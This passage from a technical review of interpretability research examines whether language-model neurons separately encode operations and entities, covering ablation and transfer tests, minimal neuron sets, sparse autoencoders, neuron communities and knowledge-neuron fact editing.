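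These results seem to conflict with those of the language study because the two ablations removed very different sets of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the units that distinguish sentences from non-words. Any task in words requires these units, so removing them disabled everything. Han and colleagues removed neurons that matter for specific choices, such as "stand" or "stands", and the models then made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason.

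Hanna and colleagues found less separation when they compared circuits for 10 tasks in five smaller models. Their circuits are sets of connections between model components rather than sets of neurons. Each circuit preserves at least 85% of the model's performance on a task when everything outside it takes values from an altered prompt. Circuits for two language tasks typically shared 15% of their connections, only slightly more than the 11% shared by circuits for a language task and a non-language task. But the language circuits did better on other language tasks than on non-language tasks. Two sets can therefore share few members and still support similar functions, so low overlap doesn't establish a dissociation without an ablation test.

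Tasks in the same domain may also have more in common than the kind of reasoning they require. Most of the arithmetic tasks have numerical answers, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format. Ablating neurons that help the model write numbers could cause some of the damage within formal reasoning, though not the damage to the logic tasks, whose answers are words or logical formulas.

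Han and colleagues checked whether similar prompts explain the overlap between neurons, and found that they explain only part of it. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. There, the analysis separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This makes similar vocabulary a less likely explanation, but a much weaker model may also lack neurons that prepare the right type of answer.

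### The same test for operations and entities

The study's four domains are much broader than an operation or an entity, and its arithmetic pairs can't separate operations from entities. In all nine arithmetic tasks, the pairs change a number but keep the operation, so the scoring can't find neurons that depend only on the operator. Stolfo and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Mean and zero ablation don't solve this, because the study used the same pairs to select the neurons to ablate.

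A researcher could adapt the method by pairing each prompt with two alternatives. For "The capital of France is", these could be "The language of France is", which changes only the operation, and "The capital of Japan is", which changes only the entity. Scoring neurons on the first kind of pair would give the operation set, and scoring them on the second would give the entity set. Han and colleagues also required the two versions of a problem to have the same number of tokens, which matters here because country names differ in length.

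Neurons that respond to the finished answer would score highly in both searches, since changing either the operation or the entity changes the answer from "Paris" to something else. Ablating these neurons would disrupt both operations and entities and could hide a real dissociation between them. The researcher should put them in a third set and ablate it separately.

The two alternatives also give a stricter test of the operation set. Replacing its activations with those from "The language of France is" should move the answer from "Paris" towards "French". Replacing them with those from "The capital of Japan is" should leave the answer as "Paris", because the operation is the same. If the model answers "Tokyo" instead, the set also encodes the entity or the answer.

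## Does the effect carry over to new prompts, and is the set unique?

Ablating a set of neurons can damage a model's answers even if the neurons carry no information about the question. Yavuz (2026) gives an example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, where Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz chose 12 neurons for their large effect under zero ablation and set them all to zero at the last token. The margin by which the correct option's score exceeded the other's fell by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. On ten new questions, zeroing the original 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

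But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Across questions, each activation typically stayed within 0.12 of its average, compared with a typical activation size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed a steady signal that the model relies on, like the hypothetical neuron in the previous section whose activation stays near 50.

Yavuz concludes there is no evidence that these neurons carry anything specific to the question. This makes it unlikely that they track the country or the answer. They could still track the operation, because every replacement value also came from a question about capitals. A "capital of" neuron and a neuron that responds to the two-option format would both be just as steady across these questions. Replacing the activations with values from two-option questions about languages would help distinguish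 them.

### The transfer test

A transfer test checks whether a set of neurons can bring an operation into a prompt that asks for a different one. In arithmetic, it could work like this:

1. Choose a target prompt, such as "9 − 3 =", and confirm that the model answers 6.
2. Run the model on a source prompt with the same numbers but a different operation, "9 + 3 =", and record the activations of the selected neurons.
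3. Run the target prompt again, replacing those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 6 to 12, which is what addition gives for these numbers.

Even if the model outputs 12, the neurons may have carried the finished answer rather than addition. The same-answer control tests this with a source prompt that has the same answer but a different operation, such as "6 × 2 =". The model should output 12 again if the neurons carry only the answer, or 27 (9 × 3) if they carry only the operation. The table shows the expected outputs when we copy activations from different sources into "9 − 3 =".

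| Source prompt | Neurons carry only the operation | Neurons carry only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 3 = | 12 | 12 |
| 6 × 2 = | 27 | 12 |
| 15 + 5 = | 12 | 20 |
| 14 − 2 = | 6 | 12 |

The source "15 + 5 =" also separates the two explanations, because its numbers differ from the target's. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) uses different subjects in its source and target prompts for a similar reason. The source "14 − 2 =" has the same operation as the target, so a change of operation can't explain any shift it causes in the answer towards 12.

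Some of the arithmetic results in earlier sections lack these controls. The activations that Naganna and colleagues copied between formats may have contained the answer. Their design also includes sources with the same operator but different operands. Copying from these should still repair the failures if the neurons encode the operation, but the high repair rates they report are for matching operands. Baeumel and colleagues always used the same operator in the source and the target, so their digit experiments don't test whether the neurons encode addition.

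Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, avoided the problem by using source prompts without numbers, which have no numerical answer to copy. They took the output of one layer of Llama-3 8B on a problem whose solution is x − y, and copied it into a problem that requires 5 + 3. The model then computed 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 5 + 3 = 8. The relevant layers were 13 and 14, before the operands reach the last token in layers 15 and 16 and before the main calculation starts around layer 18. This is good evidence that the model represents subtraction separately from the numbers, but copying a whole layer's output doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

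Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, moved an operation from numbers to letters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shan recorded the residual stream when the model had to give the number before 3 and when it had to give the number after 3, then took the difference. Adding this difference to a prompt that asks for the letter after "i" should move the answer from "j" towards "h". Because the source answers are numbers, the model can't be copying one of them.

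On average, this shifted the model's preference 55% of the way from the original answer to the new one. Random vectors of the same length shifted it only 3%, but the difference between another pair of operations shifted it 29%, so about half of the effect was not specific to the intended operation. Of the 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations that Shan planned to test, only this one passed in both rounds of the experiment. The low pass rate is mostly due to the model's inaccuracy on the underlying tasks, which kept most of the other combinations from qualifying.

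### Heads that pass three checks and fail the fourth

The most thorough transfer test so far is in Quirke (2026), *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which examined attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, and times.

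Quirke used three common checks before testing for transfer:

- Zeroing the head harms one kind of computation more than the others.
- A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- Restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.

One Qwen head for times did well on these checks. Zeroing it and four other heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875 for times and by at most 0.486 for any other kind of prompt. Quirke also zeroed this head alone. Restoring its output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it only as the model produced the answer repaired 6%, so the head mattered mainly before the answer began.

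Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt that adds hours to a time into one that subtracts them. This raised the log probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, but the same log probability rose by 1.338 in a control where the source and target prompts required the same computation. The head therefore seems to transfer general information about the source prompt rather than addition.

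Quirke presents eight heads or groups of heads that passed all three checks and mattered mainly while the model read the prompt. None transferred its operation. For five of them, the source answer's log probability fell or barely changed (−0.21 to +0.001). For the other three, the controls had a similar effect to the real transfer. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 prompts per computation. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these transfers.

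A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. Quirke checked this with a function vector, a direction that is calculated from examples of a task and can make a model perform that task. In Qwen prompts that left the task unclear, adding the vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at 0%. The head experiments also had to override an explicit request, so this check doesn't show that the method would have detected a successful transfer in those experiments.

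Quirke also trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract modulo 10. In one run, the model developed a compact representation of the operation, and changing it switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random vector. This shows that a request can be overridden in principle, though the evidence comes only from a toy model and from changes to the residual stream. So Quirke doesn't claim that the larger models lack a transferable representation of the operation.

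### From heads to neurons

The three checks don't guarantee transfer for neurons either, because the argument doesn't depend on the component being a head. However, the negative results may not carry over to neurons. Heads move information between tokens, whereas neurons compute on one token at a time, and Quirke didn't test MLP blocks.

Operations do seem to transfer when researchers copy the whole residual stream at the last token, as Agarwal and Cheng et al. both did. Copying one head's output works less well, likely because the other components still compute the original operation and their combined effect is larger. The same could happen with a small set of neurons. If a neuron transfer fails, the neurons may not carry the operation, or the set may be too small to override the rest of the model. Copying progressively larger sets would help distinguish these two explanations.

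A set of neurons that works in one prompt format also may not work in another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A set of neurons that transfers "capital of" between open-ended questions therefore needs a separate test on multiple-choice questions.

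### Twelve neurons on new riddles

Yavuz's other experiment comes closer to a transfer test for neurons. It used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps of similar questions about cities, states and capitals.

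For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons using a single wording and then kept the set fixed. The set contained the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six ranked by a gradient-based estimate. Yavuz replaced their activations at the last token with those from a prompt containing only the riddle's first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". Across Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with 10 or 11 riddles each, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

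The experiment had no same-answer control, so the neurons may have represented the answer "Simba" rather than the operation "main character of". A source question such as "Who is Mufasa's son?" would help distinguish the two, because it has the same answer but a different operation.

Some of the effect also came from simply disrupting the model. On a scale where 100% leaves the model exactly undecided between the two answers, activations from the matching source question had a median effect of 152% to 189%, depending on the model. Activations from a different riddle still had an effect of 85% to 92%.

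When Yavuz reworded a riddle, the same subsets of the 12 neurons had the largest effects, with a rank correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 between the two wordings in each model. On other riddles, the 12 neurons had a median effect of 9% to 18%, even when the activations came from the new riddle's own first step. The neurons therefore depend on the riddle's content and not just its wording.

This result doesn't show whether the neurons track the operation or the entity, because most pairs of riddles differ in both. A few pairs differ only in the entity, such as the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower and the capital of the country with the Pyramids of Giza. If the neurons track the operation, they should transfer much better between these riddles than between unrelated ones, but Yavuz reports only the combined result for all pairs.

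### Which of the 12 are needed?

Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure the effect of every subset. This shows whether the effects are additive, meaning that the effect of replacing several neurons equals the sum of their separate effects. In the riddles they were roughly additive. The sum explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although a subset's actual effect was only about 80% of the sum. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons clearly departed from additivity. However, the method of choosing neurons favours those that have an effect on their own, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

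A set is minimal if it changes the answer but no smaller subset of it does. Suppose that neurons A, B, C and D reduce the margin by 4, 3, 3 and 2, that these effects add up, and that the answer changes only if the total exceeds the original margin of 5. Four pairs are minimal sets: A and B, A and C, A and D, and B and C. The last two have no neuron in common. If the original margin were 7 and the neurons' effects stayed the same, no pair would be enough, but any three neurons would be, so any two minimal sets would share at least two neurons.

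More generally, if the neurons' effects are additive and none increases the margin, two sets with no neurons in common can each change the answer only if all the neurons together reduce the margin by more than twice its original size. Whether a set looks unique therefore depends partly on how confident the model was in its original answer.

In the 28 cases where all 12 neurons changed the answer, the smallest subset that still changed it had between one and eight neurons. A single neuron was enough in eight cases. For the Lion King riddle, the smallest subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

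In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two minimal sets had no neuron in common. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, although the made-up example gives a reason to expect this pattern. Yavuz identified the alternative sets from the scores of the two answers and didn't check whether each one changed the text the model wrote.

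If two separate sets can each transfer an operation, "the neurons for this operation" does not identify a single set. Two researchers could report sets with no neuron in common and both be right that their set is sufficient. A more accurate report would give each neuron's contribution and the total contribution needed to change the answer. The 17 cases may understate the problem, because Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the 12 chosen neurons, and other sufficient sets may exist elsewhere in the model.

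### Alternatives or links in a chain?

Two separate sets of neurons are alternative ways to do something only if the model still succeeds when one of them is ablated. If ablating either set makes the model fail, the model may need both. Some of the relation units in Llama 2 seem to be partial alternatives.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for separate sets of neurons that store the same fact. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) defines them as sets where activating any one is enough for the model to express the fact, and suppressing all of them prevents the model from expressing it. These sets are not fully interchangeable, because each may also store other facts.

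In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two largely different circuits in GPT-2 that could each work out which of two people received something. They trained a search method to find a circuit, a set of connections between model components, that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. Each answered every question correctly on its own.

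Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits coexist in the normal model, and are not backup mechanisms that become active only when another component fails. The evidence for this is less clear. When they removed either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, although the rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the other circuit. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or the remaining connections interfere with what is left of the other circuit. A circuit that can do a task alone may therefore not be what the intact model uses.

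## Is a single neuron the right thing to look for?

If two non-overlapping sets of neurons can each change a model's answer, neurons may be the wrong units to divide the model into. Many interpretability researchers thought so for several years and looked instead for directions in a model's activations that each represent one concept. Several papers from 2026 have reopened the question.

### Why one neuron might not be enough

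The case against neurons starts from superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own pattern of activations:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect A by taking the dot product of the activations with A's pattern. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is, so the layer can distinguish A from B and C. If A and B are both present, their patterns add to (0.5, 0.87) and the result for A falls to 0.5. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this interference. Interference does little harm if the concepts are rare. If A and B each appear independently on 1% of tokens, they appear together on only one token in 10,000.

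Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so ablating it to remove A would also weaken B and C. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, in small models built to study superposition, the most common and important concepts have their own neurons and the rarer ones share neurons. If large language models do the same, a common operation such as addition is more likely to have its own neurons than an obscure village is.

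Neurons in real models did appear to respond to more than one feature each. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the evidence back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns each.

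The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an extra network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. It turns a vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, into a long list of feature activations f, and then rebuilds x from them. Leaving out some constant terms, the calculation is

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x ≈ W_dec f

Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original while keeping most features at zero. Because each feature has its own direction, an SAE could have separate features for A, B and C even though the layer has only two neurons. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Both only approximate what they replace, so part of the model's computation is always missing from the features.

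### Neurons against learned features

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The researchers measured the margin by which the model preferred the correct verb form ("are" over "is", for example). They ranked neurons or features on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns, kept the top ones and set all the others to their averages. On 40 new pairs, they calculated

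faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

where m_all is the intact model's margin, m_kept is the margin with only the selected neurons working normally, and m_none is the margin with all of them at their averages. If these margins were 6, 5.5 and 1, the faithfulness would be 4.5/5 = 0.9. The reverse test set the selected neurons to their averages and left the rest alone, which should destroy the preference if the selection is complete.

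About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of SAE features of similar size did no better. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from output coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons, probably because the function σ acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align concepts with neurons rather than with output coordinates. The arithmetic results for GPT-J and the results in *The LLM Language Network* also came from units that are not neurons, so where those results are weak or untidy, they provide little evidence against neurons.

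The attribution score also mattered. Arora and colleagues got their best results with RelP, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by a modified gradient. The function σ multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as fixed when computing the gradient. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, the ordinary calculation attributes the full 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Halving attributes 3 to each, for the correct total of 6. RelP needs one backward pass, while they used ten for integrated gradients.

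These results show that a few neurons can be enough for a task, but not that each has a clear meaning. A circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons would pass the same tests. Singular versus plural is also one of the most common distinctions in English, so the small models would lead us to expect dedicated neurons for it. Arora and colleagues found neurons for a less basic task, answering questions about cities, states and capitals, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

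### Features that turn out to be neurons

If neurons were the wrong units, a network free to learn its own directions should mostly learn directions that don't match individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) checked this in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They first split each neuron by the sign of its activation. When the gate is clearly open, σ returns roughly its input, so the activation is about p × q, where p = w_gate · x and q = w_up · x. This product can also be written as

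pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²) / 4

A large positive activation therefore requires p + q to be large, so x must line up with w_gate + w_up. A large negative activation requires p − q to be large, so x must line up with w_gate − w_up. The two halves of the neuron, which researchers also call its poles, detect different directions and push the residual stream opposite ways.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is usually within 0.03 of zero, so matches this close don't happen by chance.

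In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features make up 6% of a transcoder's features in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model. They are active far more often than other features, so they account for 58% and 83% of all feature activations, respectively. Their share is usually much lower in early layers. Entity cells and other early stages of factual recall are in those layers, so this evidence for neurons is weakest in the layers where one would look for entity neurons.

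Neuron features are also more likely than other features to reappear when a transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting from different random values. In transcoders with 128,000 features, about 94% of the neuron features reappeared in a second run, compared with about 5% of the others. But their claim that only neuron features recur is too strong, because in transcoders with a million features, slightly more than half of the 22,000 features that reappeared were not neuron features, although these were active less often than the neuron features.

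The match is mainly with a neuron's strongest activations. In the layer examined most closely, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a neuron's examples could be told apart from those of other neurons. Neurons did about as well as features on their strongest activations, but clearly worse when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron could therefore look like a clean "capital of" neuron in its top ten examples and still respond weakly to many other things. Ablating the neuron would remove those weak responses too.

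Neurons did worst on particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature's text contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it has a choice of MLP blocks for each token, the neuron's text contained the phrase 20% of the time. Many entities have names like these, made of two ordinary words that mean something specific only together. The result therefore gives some reason to prefer learned features for obscure people and places, although the phrases did not test entities directly.

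### Does each neuron have one job?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026). He argued that most neurons in modern models have a single understandable role and that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

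Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. In a 2020 paper, he and his co-authors described one of its neurons as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

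Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually picks up related patterns during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

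Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples are still polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Its history may explain how "iy" and "do it yourself" came to share a neuron, but ablating the neuron to remove one would still damage the other. A common theme is also easy to find after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, insulin and several other things, all made in Italy. With enough ingenuity, a person or a language model could probably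 unite many random lists this way. A better test is whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new examples, including ones that should leave it inactive.

The headline numbers are also hard to compare with older ones. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about whether other people would judge the same neurons the same way. The 90% figure comes from a different model, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7%, as thezvi also points out. A companion paper with the technical details had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

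Even a perfect audit would leave the main question about operations and entities open, because one job can involve both. Neuron 8887, from the addition study, has a job that can be described in one sentence, yet it responds to a combination of the starting hour and the offset. A neuron that detected only "capital of France" would also count as having a single meaning. Cammarata says he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them "more as control flow", with each neuron opening or closing part of the network. If he is right, neurons might be better suited to tracking operations than entities, although the audit's published numbers don't measure this.

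Nanda also worries that a list of what each neuron does may not reveal what several neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times's version of his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a harmful plan when active at the same time as a neuron for socks.

### Groups of neurons

Groups might capture some of what single neurons miss. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. All five researchers work at Goodfire, where Cammarata also works. Their method had four steps:

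1. For each of 10 million prompts, score every neuron at the last token by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's most likely next token. Record the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Run an algorithm that finds clusters of linked neurons, called communities, and keep those with up to 128 neurons.
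4. Test the communities by zero ablation on another 10 million prompts.

The tests measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the KL divergence between the probabilities before and after ablation:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. If the model was originally certain of one token, the KL divergence reduces to −log q. Ablating the community had to give a divergence of at least 0.7, which would cut that token's probability to about half or less. Ablating all the other neurons in the same layers had to give at most 0.2, which would leave the probability at 82% or more. Shilov and colleagues also required that ablating both together substantially damaged the model's prediction. Without this condition, any group would look sufficient in a layer that didn't matter for the prompt.

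The communities exclude 17 "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. These neurons stayed active during the sufficiency test, which makes it less likely that a group fails only because zero ablation has removed a steady signal that the whole model relies on.

One community, which includes six neurons in six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", ablating all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. When Shilov and colleagues kept those six and four always-on neurons and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. But ablating any one of the six alone did almost nothing, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them was important.

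Other communities look more like operations. Ablating a seven-neuron community stopped the model from copying the name "Delta" from earlier in a text about malware. A 42-neuron community supports multiplication, division and unit conversion, and an eight-neuron community in layers 18 and 19 supports addition. In the published example for addition, the text mentions 43 cases, 40 of them in one place, and the model has to supply the remaining three. After ablation, it wrote "four". This is subtraction, so the community may track the result or the numbers involved rather than addition itself.

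Shilov and colleagues checked their scoring against the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in layer 18. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores on arithmetic prompts included 61–93% of them, or at least 17. A random 40 would probably have included none. However, this ranking used prompts chosen for arithmetic. The community discovered from general text has only eight neurons, so it must miss at least 20 of the 28. This may be partly because the method recorded only five neurons per layer on each prompt, so a mechanism that uses more than five at once in one layer would never appear whole.

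Most of the model's behaviour is still unexplained. Some community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Shilov and colleagues tried every subset of a community's layers on each prompt, which gave each community several chances to pass. Some of the remaining prompts may depend on groups that the method missed, and others on activity spread over too many neurons to form a small group.

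In a related study, Tigges and colleagues (2026) examined neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Shilov and colleagues report that the study produced short descriptions that can predict a neuron's strong activations. Predicting activations is a more demanding test of Cammarata's claim than agreeing on a theme, but this test again concerns strong activations, where neurons already performed best.

### Where in the prompt the operation is marked

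Neurons, features and groups all have activations at every token, so choosing a better unit doesn't help a researcher who reads it in the wrong place. Tang and colleagues, for example, used box prompts to study changes of state. They located the representations by token and layer, as directions in the residual stream, and did not look for individual MLP neurons.

Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from CodeLlama-13B's activations at a token whether an object was in a box, absent or removed. For "Remove the jar from Box 2", the classifiers could detect the removal at both "jar" and the box number, and were somewhat more accurate at the box number. The researchers then erased the directions the classifiers used, in one layer at a time, and asked the model what was in the box.

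Erasing the directions at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Erasing them at the box number didn't, although the information was easier to read there. For "Put the watch into Box 1", erasing the directions at the box number in a few early layers made the model leave out the watch while still listing the other object in the box. Erasing them at "watch" had a smaller effect. When an object is moved, the model seems to mark the removal on the object and the placement on the new box.

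A removal mark on the object is risky because of word order. The box number comes after "jar", so the activity at "jar" can't depend on it. The mark can show that the jar was removed, but not which box it came from. This did no harm in the original prompts, because each object was in only one box. Removing an object from any box, whether or not that box was relevant to the question, made the model rank the object lower among the possible answers.

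The model also doesn't keep a running list of where each object is. At the last token of the prompt, classifiers could identify which of the mentioned objects were in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but they could locate those objects among all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant instructions only when it reaches the question, so a neuron that tracked the jar's current location throughout the prompt would be surprising.

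Tang and colleagues used the removal mark to predict three kinds of mistake and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in both Box 0 and Box 3, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
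| The prompt removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The second situation is the clearest test, because the instruction is valid and the other pill should obviously still be in Box 3. In the first, the instruction is a mistake, and a person might also wonder whether the writer meant the hat in Box 3. In the third, the model has to notice that the peach came back after being removed. CodeLlama often failed, but the larger model almost always succeeded, so it must have some way to override the mark.

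Erasing the mark at the object's token in the best layer restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third. Erasing the removal mark doesn't give the model information about which instruction came last. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 59%, 74% and 50%, though the last is based on only about three failures.

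## When is a localised neuron a good target for editing?

An edit has to replace the model's answer with a chosen one, whereas an ablation only has to remove it. Suppose a researcher wants a model to name Lyon as the capital of France. After the edit, the model must answer "Lyon" (reliability), give the same answer when the question is reworded (generality), and still correctly name France's currency and Japan's capital (locality).

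Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that setting an activation to zero can be used either to diagnose what a component does or to deliberately change the model's behaviour. A neuron that is useful for diagnosis may still be a poor target for editing.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known attempt to edit facts through single neurons comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used BERT-base, which has 36,864 neurons in 12 layers, and prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each fact, they looked for what they called knowledge neurons:

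1. Write the fact in several ways, using about nine templates per relation on average.
2. For each prompt, use integrated gradients to score every neuron's effect at the blank on the probability of the correct answer.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score on that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that most of the paraphrases share.

"Most" meant 70% at first, but Dai and colleagues adjusted this threshold for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average. Because they chose the threshold to produce a small number of neurons, that number isn't evidence that a fact depends on only a few neurons.

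Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29% of its original value, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Choosing neurons by activation alone gave sets of similar size, but setting those to zero reduced the probability by only 1.5%.

To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues changed each neuron's output vector:

v_i → v_i − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are the model's vectors for the old and new answers. They tried this on ten facts per relation. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

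The side effects of an edit depend on whether the neuron tracks an operation or an entity. After the edit, a neuron with activation a also adds a(8t′ − t) to the residual stream, so the edit takes effect wherever the neuron is active. The "capital" neuron from the section on prompts had an activation of 5 for France and 6 for Japan. Editing it to favour "Lyon" would push the model towards "Lyon" more strongly on the question about Japan than on the one about France. Editing a neuron that tracked France would instead push the model towards "Lyon" on questions about the country's language and currency. The best target for this edit would be active only on "capital of France", so its activity would show a large interaction between operation and entity.

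Each knowledge neuron is supposed to belong to one pair of operation and entity, but the evidence is incomplete. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, so some of the neurons probably track the relation or the type of answer. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. But most of these pairs also have different entities, so the low overlap doesn't rule out neurons that track the entity. A better test would compare the neurons for Ireland's capital with those for Ireland's continent.

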